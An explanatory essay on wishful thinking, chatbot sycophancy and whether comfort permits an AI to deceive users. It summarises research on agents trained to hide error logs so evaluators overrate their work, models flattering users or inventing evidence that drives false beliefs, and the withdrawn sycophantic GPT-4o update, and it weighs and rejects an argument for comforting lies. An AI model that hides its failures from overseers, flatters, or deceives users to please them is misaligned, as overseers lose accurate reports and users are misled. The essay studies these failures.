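A doctor may not know exactly what a patient prefers, so Schweizer and Szech suggest offering a menu of tests. Besides the exact test, patients could choose one that tells a quarter, half or three quarters of healthy people that they are healthy and gives everyone else the same vague result. If each patient has a 50% risk, a lab can produce the half version by mixing two patients' samples and testing the mixture.

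The hope that a mixed test leaves can be fragile. If the mixture contains the gene and the other person later tests negative on an exact test, the woman will know she is a carrier as soon as she hears that result.

Vague tests don't suit everyone either. Lipnowski and Mathevet consider people whose discomfort grows in proportion to how far their beliefs move from where they started. For them, an adviser should reveal either everything or nothing.

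### What changes for a wishful listener

A wishful thinker's average belief does depend on how much an honest adviser tells her. Suppose the woman is set on the long career and, as in the earlier example, her wishes multiply her odds of being healthy by 4. If she hears nothing, she puts her risk at 20%. After a bad result from the mixed test, her odds of being healthy should be 1:2 but become 2:1, so she puts her risk at 33%. Her average belief with that test is 25%, including the one time in four when the result is good. With an exact test, her wishes can't change what she believes, so the average is 50%.

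With V = −10p, a Bayesian would average −5 whatever an honest adviser told her. The wishful thinker averages −2 with silence, −2.5 with the mixed test and −5 with the exact test. Silence thus gives her 3 of the 5 points that a lie would gain, and this comfort comes from an error that the adviser did not cause but left uncorrected.

Wishful thinking also changes what honest messages can persuade people to do. In Augias and Barreto's example of a preventive treatment, a Bayesian would accept the treatment once the chance of a high infection risk passed 27%, but a wishful thinker would accept it only once that chance passed 69%. Suppose that 20 of 100 districts are high-risk, and a health agency wants as many people as possible to accept the treatment. It could announce that it will warn all 20, plus some of the others, without saying which warnings are precautionary. Bayesians would accept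 the treatment as long as the agency warned no more than 75 districts, because 20 in 75 is about 27%. With wishful thinkers, the agency could warn at most 29.

Someone who encourages risk has the opposite advantage. By the same rule, the wishful woman would choose the long career at any risk up to about 57%, while a Bayesian would switch to early retirement at 40%. An employer who wanted her to stay could therefore persuade her with much weaker good news than a Bayesian would need.

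Advisers can also choose which explanation of the evidence to offer. Qiao suggests that a sender who knows what someone hopes for could offer an explanation that fits both the facts and the hope. Given Qiao's results, people who rely on a single explanation may be especially easy to influence this way. Qiao cites Filiz-Ozbay and Liu's *Information manipulation of wishful thinkers* (2026) on how senders react to wishful listeners.

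## How training on approval produces flattery, and what users choose

Chatbots also give advice, which they learn to do partly from people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater who compares two replies can judge only what she believes happened, and her choice also reflects how the replies made her feel. Training can therefore reward a chatbot for a good result, for a false impression of one, or for a pleasant feeling. In effect, the chatbot gets the boiler assistant's reward, u(s) + κv(b), but with the rater's guess about the boiler in place of its true condition.

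Suppose a rater compares a true but worrying answer with a false but reassuring one. In this invented example, reassurance is worth one point to her and truth is worth two. The reassuring answer leads by a point and wins 73% of the time if she can't tell which answer is true, but trails by a point and wins 27% of the time if she can. When half of all raters can tell, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the reward model gives them the same score. Training then doesn't favor the true answer, even though these raters care twice as much about truth as about comfort.

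### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when an AI agent knows everything it has done but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. From what she observes, o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events, s, took place. If G(s) is how much she values those events, standard training gives the agent's work the value

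G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

This is how good the work looks to her. In this model, she wants only good results and gets no pleasure from her beliefs, so any deception comes entirely from her limited view.

Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its work more than she otherwise would. In overjustification, the agent does worse work to stop her from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much he did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

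They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training picks the wrong behaviour, provided that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. An agent that is best according to her feedback but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to an agent that is best in fact but not according to her feedback.

In the paper's example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can then try to install a second program. The second installation works half the time. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error messages.

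| What the agent does | Value if it works | Value if it fails | True average | How a failure looks | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −5 | 3 | −2 | 4.5 |

After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, which would be worth 1, and that it hid a failure, which would be worth −5. Her expected value is −2, higher than the −4 for an open failure, so training favours hiding errors even though she suspects the agent may be doing so.

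Training would favour openness only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log concealed a failure. But suspicion can cause the other problem. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. To an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks like −4.4. The agent then tries the installation openly, which is worth −2.5 on average, because the evaluator rates even a visible failure above a silent log.

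An evaluator's wish for comfort gives the agent more reason to hide errors. If a log without error messages also gives her one unit of relief, a hidden failure looks better to her than an open one unless she is completely certain that the agent is hiding something.

If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, the agent's work would look as good on average as it really was. Developers could instead account for the evaluator's limited view in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed. It produced the right behaviour in three but failed in the one shown in the table. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's feedback is consistent with her liking the ones where it was.

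### From a laboratory finding to a withdrawn product

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues documented it in 2023 in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises that work as showing that models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to have written it. Human preference data could also favour replies that agreed with the user, even when they were no more truthful.

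On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Because user ratings had helped cause the problem, they were a poor way to detect it. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials rated it well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these ratings persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

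Later models still often agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models between March and August 2025 on 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in every case that they were, but the models sided with the user 51% of the time on average.

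In November 2026, Naveed and Fain published scores for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. With no special instructions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time across subjects, where a neutral model would average 50%. They also asked it factual questions while a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, and it ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time. This rose to 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and fell to 8.7% when they told it to please the user. On ordinary questions with no user pushing back, it scored 53 to 54% whatever its instructions, so telling it to please the user hadn't reduced its knowledge.

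GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better or worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time in how sycophantic the replies were.

### Whether people want flattery

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people with the validating chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more and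 were 13% more inclined to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

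Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt better after each conversation than those who talked to the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the difference may be smaller in everyday use.

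Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to give a stranger and what a company would earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. People who had talked to the chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people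 enough they hadn't considered to outweigh its bias.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as if they had never talked to it. People found this chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference was marginally significant.

Naveed and Fain also tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on people: the ordinary version, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to be more agreeable. When 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the chatbots, they rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The more agreeable versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. In a second study,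 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had drafted, and the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final email.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A real conflict with someone | Validating and condemning chatbots | People trusted the validating one more and were less willing to make amends |
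| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% chose the agreeable one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, mostly about money | No chatbot, an ordinary one and a more agreeable one | The ordinary one drew choices together, and people liked the more agreeable one less |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions and emails | Accuracy-first, ordinary and more agreeable chatbots | People liked the accuracy-first one least and the others about equally |

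People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that condemns or challenges them, but they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give, which is a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a majority preferred the agreeable chatbot, but this doesn't contradict the other results because their study did not include an ordinary chatbot. Their neutral chatbot's responses went through an extra step to remove validating language, which may have made it seem colder than the chatbots people normally use.

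The results about harm differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues had no participants who thought about their conflict alone, so we can't tell how much of the gap in willingness to make amends came from validation making people stubborn and how much from condemnation making them sorry. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group, and people who used the ordinary chatbot did not move further in the direction they were leaning than people in that group did.

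The tasks probably matter too. An investor may have overlooked a fact that any competent chatbot would mention. In a quarrel, the chatbot hears only one side, and Cheng and colleagues found that the validating chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People also have more of their self-image at stake in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann's results count somewhat against the self-image explanation, because they were much the same for moral and non-moral decisions. But deciding how much to give a stranger is less personal than deciding whether to apologise to a friend.

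Cheng and colleagues' participants described the validating chatbot as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the condemning one that way. Many apparently thought they were getting an honest opinion. Their higher trust therefore seems to come more from failing to notice the flattery than from deciding to accept it, and it is not evidence that they would give up the truth for comfort.

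The choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' study are better evidence that people want comfort, because participants cited feeling understood, not better advice, as a reason. But nobody told them that one chatbot would agree with almost anything. Someone who enjoys feeling understood may enjoy it much less after learning that the chatbot would have agreed just as much with the opposite opinion.

Naveed and Fain make a similar point about their own results. They measured accuracy in one set of tests and approval in another, so no participant chose between a true answer and a pleasant false one. Their instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone rather than the disagreement itself.

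Some people notice flattery and want it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and some 140,000 comments on them. Users detected flattery by giving the chatbot bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else or putting the same question to a rival system. Many were irritated by it. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought out affirming replies for emotional support.

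This is the clearest evidence of a knowing preference for comfort, though we can't infer how common it is from people who post on a forum about ChatGPT. We also don't know whether these users would accept falsehoods. A lonely person may want warmth without wanting the chatbot to tell her anything false. A more direct test would be to explain to people beforehand how each chatbot behaves, let them choose one for a particular purpose, and ask whether they still want it when its reassurance might be untrue.

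### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Flattery can distort people's beliefs even if they reason perfectly and don't want to be flattered. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this for a chatbot that offers examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right.

Suppose either A or B is true, and 100 people think the two equally likely. Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time. If A is true and an impartial source gives each person one piece of evidence, 60 people get evidence for A and raise their belief in it to 60%. The other 40 get evidence for B and lower their belief in A to 40%. The average belief in A rises from 50% to 52%, and with more evidence it would approach 100%.

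Now suppose that each person tells a chatbot their best guess, and it picks evidence as if that guess were true. Of the 50 who guess A, 30 get evidence for A and 20 for B. Of the 50 who guess B, 20 get evidence for A and 30 for B. In total, 50 people get evidence for each side, so the average belief in A stays at 50% however many rounds they play. But after many rounds, about half are nearly certain of A and the rest nearly certain of B, whichever is true. They have all followed Bayes' rule, and their only error is thinking the chatbot is impartial.

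To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

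When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without special instructions, only 5.9% did, no better than the 8.4% who succeeded when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions became 5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those with random sequences became 57 points less confident. More people with random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected that comparison.

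People have little reason to hope that a rule is about numbers going up by two, so a wish for comfort can't explain this result. They failed to notice that the chatbot was choosing examples to fit their guesses.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One of these people was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

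Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user starts out unsure whether a claim is true and gives an opinion in each round. Some of the time, the chatbot replies with whatever will most strengthen that opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. The rest of the time, it reports a randomly chosen fact. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

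Conversations with an impartial chatbot almost never led to a firm false belief. Such beliefs became significantly more common when the chatbot flattered in only one round in ten, and they formed in half of all conversations when it always flattered. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made these beliefs less common but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention.

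Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped, because they could then estimate how often it did so and discount what it told them. Warned users could detect a chatbot that flattered most of the time, so the danger was greatest when it flattered at a moderate rate. A chatbot that selected true facts harmed warned users more than one that made things up, because selection is harder to detect.

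A perfect reasoner who knows about the flattery can still go wrong, because Bayes' rule guarantees only that her beliefs are right on average, and the evidence she happens to get will sometimes mislead her. Still, when she is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong only about one time in 100. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real users are also less careful than simulated ones. Torres, for example, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but went on believing it. But real users may have friends, doctors or newspapers to correct them, and the simulated users have none.

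Neither model includes users who want a particular answer. Suppose that B is true but all 100 people hope for A, and that this hope multiplies the odds they give A by 4, as in the earlier Huntington disease example. They are then 80% confident in A, so 80 of them tell Batista and Griffiths' chatbot that A is true and 20 say B. The chatbot gives 56 people evidence for A, whereas an impartial source would give it to 40. Even someone with no stake in the question who took the chatbot's evidence at face value would put A at 51.2% on average, compared with 48% with impartial evidence.

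An agreeable chatbot can give people what looks like evidence for what they hope is true. If the woman tells it that she is probably healthy and it replies with reasons to think so, she has grounds for her low estimate that don't depend on her dread. She might then keep the estimate even after a cure removed the dread. To a preference learner observing her at that point, the estimate would look like an honest mistake, although it began as wishful thinking.

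## Whether a wish for comfort permits an AI to deceive

If people want comfort from a chatbot, it may seem that the chatbot is entitled to provide it, even by lying. The argument runs as follows:

1. People want certain comforting beliefs.
2. An assistant should give people what they want.
3. Deception can supply those beliefs.
4. So an assistant may deceive people to comfort them.

To deceive someone, here, is to try to make them believe something one thinks is false.

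### What a person who wants comfort is asking for

Suppose a man's dog has died. He may want the dog to have felt no pain, which nothing a chatbot tells him can change. He may want to believe it felt no pain, yet be furious to learn that someone had lied to him about it. He has asked for deception only if he wants to hear that it felt no pain whether or not that is true. People clearly want comforting beliefs, so the first premise holds, but the argument works only if they also want to be deceived. Some Reddit users knowingly seek affirmation from ChatGPT, but many people who like an agreeable chatbot seem to think it is being honest.

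The second premise is too simple because people's wishes conflict. Someone who wants to hear that her business plan is brilliant also wants to keep her savings. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes passages in which OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. But the model must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. An assistant that lied because it expected her to be grateful later would be treating its prediction that way.

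Deception can give someone a comforting belief, as the third premise claims, but only while they don't suspect it. It is also often unnecessary. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they knew it was insincere.

### Agreeing in advance

Medicine has a similar example in the open-label placebo, a dummy pill that the doctor tells the patient is a dummy. In a 2010 trial, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave such pills to some of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome and no pills to the others. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others. The trial was small and relied on patients' own reports, but it suggests that a placebo can give some comfort even when patients know what it is.

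Encouragement need not deceive the person who asked for it. A runner who asks a friend to shout "nearly there" at every corner knows it won't always be true, and may still run faster. A surprise party does deceive the guest, but the host reveals it within hours, and the guest can then object.

Consent is harder to get when the comfort depends on believing something false. If the man asks a chatbot to say that his dog felt no pain, regardless of what happened, its answer gives him no reason to believe it. A vaguer request, such as "go easy on me", makes the answer easier to believe, but also makes it less clear that he agreed to a lie.

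He also needs a way to change his mind, but someone who doesn't know he is being deceived doesn't know when to withdraw his consent. He could set limits beforehand, for instance by giving the permission an end date and excluding anything that affects a decision.

### White lies among people

Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Few people are so strict. Many utilitarians think lies are wrong only because of their effects, and if so, praising an ugly present may be harmless or even kind.

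The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that liars tend to judge their lies from their own point of view. They overrate the good their lies do and overlook the damage to trust, which adds up because white lies are so common. Bok would ask whether the liar could justify the lie in public to reasonable people, including those who might be deceived.

Mowshowitz tries to avoid white lies but accepts that many good people tell them more freely. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, he makes exceptions for falsehoods that everyone has agreed to allow, as in the board game Diplomacy, and for harmless jokes if the truth comes out within a few minutes.

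The custom of praising presents also gives people some protection, because everyone knows to discount the praise. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question has no such protection. She asks because she expects the answer to be informative.

### False statements, omissions and tone

An assistant could try to avoid lying by choosing its words carefully. The philosopher Jennifer Saul describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. If the doctor says only "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy", the statement is true but deceives her as much as a lie would. Saul argues that misleading someone in this way is not, in general, morally better than lying.

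Flattery can work the same way. Du and colleagues point out that it may consist of accurate statements that play up someone's merits and leave out their faults. An assistant therefore deceives when it tries to create a belief it thinks is false. Using a gentle tone or a slow pace doesn't do that. Withholding a test result from a patient who has asked not to hear it doesn't either, since she knows there may be something to hear. Her right not to know allows her doctor to stay silent, but not to tell her falsely that she is healthy.

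### When everyone knows that the system comforts people

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether they could have saved a pet that died, and the true answer is yes for 40 of them. An honest chatbot can reassure the other 60 that they could not have. If it instead tells all 100 that nothing could have been done, anyone who knows it always says this must still assume a 40% chance that they could have saved their pet. The 40 feel better than they would with honest answers, but the 60 feel worse because they can no longer rely on the reassurance, so on average people are no more hopeful.

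A company that allows comforting lies therefore has a dilemma. If it publishes the policy, the lies stop working on anyone who reads it. If it hides the policy, it is deceiving people about the chatbot as well as about their pets. Many users would never read the policy, so the lies might keep working for years, but journalists and researchers test popular chatbots and report what they find.

The number of users doesn't by itself determine whether an AI may tell a comforting lie. If a lie helps 999 people in 1,000 and harms one, telling it a million times helps 999,000 and harms 1,000, which is the same ratio. But a friend who tells a white lie can see how the listener reacts, and different friends make different mistakes. A single chatbot may repeat the same misjudgment in every similar conversation, and can damage trust in all its other answers.

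### Wishes that the chatbot has shaped

People who use a soothing chatbot may come to want more soothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new users would accept comforting falsehoods, and 50% would after a year. If the company treats the later wishes as permission to deceive, it is relying on wishes that its chatbot helped create. Nobody has shown that this happens, though Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to a chatbot that validated them.

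A defender of comforting lies could rightly reply that no wish is free of influence, since friends and parents shape people's wishes too, and a blunt chatbot would also change its users' tastes. But a company could explain how each kind of chatbot behaves to people who have tried both, and then ask which they want. A wish that people still hold after this explanation deserves more respect than one they hold only because they don't know how the chatbot behaves.

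### The best defence of a kind lie

Saul's dying woman has no decisions left to make, so the truth would help nobody and would fill her last hour with grief. The psychologist Emma Levine reported in 2022 that people tend to consider deception ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm, and want others to deceive them in such cases. On this view, insisting on honesty would harm the woman for the sake of a rule that is supposed to protect her.

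One reply is that the doctor could comfort her without lying, by talking about how much her son loved her. This often works, but she has asked a direct question, and she might infer what happened from an evasive answer.

A better reply is that an assistant often doesn't know enough to justify the lie. Suppose a lie spares someone 10 units of distress if she never needs or discovers the truth, but leaves her 90 units worse off otherwise. Lying is then better only if the assistant is more than 90% sure that she never will. A doctor at a deathbed may be that sure, but a chatbot that has read a few messages usually can't be. Training on people's approval may also teach a chatbot to make exceptions to honesty too easily, because the people it deceives give it good ratings.

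Someone can therefore think the doctor should lie and still want a rule that forbids chatbots to lie. In a few cases, the rule would cause pain that a lie could have prevented. But without it, people would have to trust the chatbot to recognise those cases, and they could not check its judgment without learning the truth.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Anthropic's constitution from January 2026, with Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have.

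| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| White lies | The model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about | Claude should not tell even white lies |
| Flattery | The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear | Claude should not give empty validation |
| Withholding | The model can raise consequences the user has overlooked, but leaves the decision to her | Claude may choose what to emphasise, but may not deceive people or give vague answers to placate them |

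The descriptions of OpenAI's rules on honesty and flattery come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). *Listing the virtues from Claude’s “Constitution”* quotes Anthropic's standard on white lies, which is stricter than the one most people apply to each other. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude's influence on society differs from any one person's.

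The two companies also handle consent differently. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says that "Do not lie" was a user-level rule in the February 2025 Model Spec. Users can still override rules at that level, so if the rule has kept its rank, a user could ask for comforting falsehoods. Anthropic instead treats some false statements as "performative", such as those Claude makes when it plays a character or argues as devil's advocate. Neither approach lets the model decide by itself that a user would be happier deceived.

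In an older version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) allowed the model to depart from the truth as a last resort to protect confidential instructions, an exception unrelated to comfort. In the same version, OpenAI told the model to avoid unrealistic reassurances in conversations about mental health.

Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Willison quotes Anthropic as finding sycophantic behaviour in 38% of the conversations about spirituality that it studied and 25% of those about relationships.

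### A mode for long-term well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. Companies could follow up days or weeks later to measure regret or progress towards a goal.

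In one example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. People rating each reply on its own would not see this harm. Anderson and colleagues want models to separate emotional support from endorsement, so that a chatbot can take someone's distress seriously without confirming their account of events.

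Training for well-being alone would not rule out deception. A user who never discovered a lie might report satisfaction and no regret in every follow-up survey. Anderson and colleagues partly guard against this by making truthfulness a separate training target and including accurate beliefs among the outcomes to measure.

Critics could call the mode paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose it, hear brief reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels could still steer people. The mode would let users consent to discomfort. This consent is easier to arrange than consent to deception because users can know about the discomfort the whole time.

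### A grieving user

The man asks the chatbot whether he could have saved his dog, which died of an illness that a vet could have treated a week earlier. The constitution has a similar example, part of which appears in *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude can point out that hindsight makes clear what was not clear at the time, and that his grief reflects how much he cared.

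This works only if it is true. If the dog had been unable to stand for a week and its owner had ignored it, telling him that he couldn't have known would be another lie. The chatbot could still tell him that people often put off frightening visits to the vet, and that one bad decision doesn't cancel years of care.

The chatbot could also begin by asking whether he wants to go through what happened or talk about the dog. If it asks everyone this, the question doesn't reveal anything about what happened. If he chooses to talk about the dog, the chatbot can avoid bringing up the medical facts, unless he has a second dog with the same symptoms. In that case he needs to know that the illness is treatable, because if the chatbot tells him a comforting lie, that dog could die too.

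### A founder with a weak business plan

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for its opinion of her plan to open a shop. The plan has a 10% chance of making $200,000 and a 90% chance of losing her $40,000 in savings. On average she would lose $16,000, and the plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one in six. If the chatbot calls the plan excellent and she comes to think her chance of success is 30%, she will expect to gain $32,000 and go ahead.

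The best argument for falsely praising the plan is that confidence might help her work harder. If it raised her true chance to 20%, she would gain $8,000 on average. But the chatbot has no good reason to expect such a large effect, and it would be risking her savings without asking her.

It can be honest and still useful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board". Here, that means telling her the plan will probably lose money, explaining which assumptions are weakest and suggesting a cheap trial, such as a market stall. She can still choose to open the shop.

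Once she has signed the lease, she may ask for encouragement instead of another assessment. The chatbot can then remind her of what she does well and help her through a bad week without mentioning the odds. But if sales are so poor that she could save half her money by closing now, the chatbot should tell her, even though she asked only for encouragement, because she has a new decision to make.
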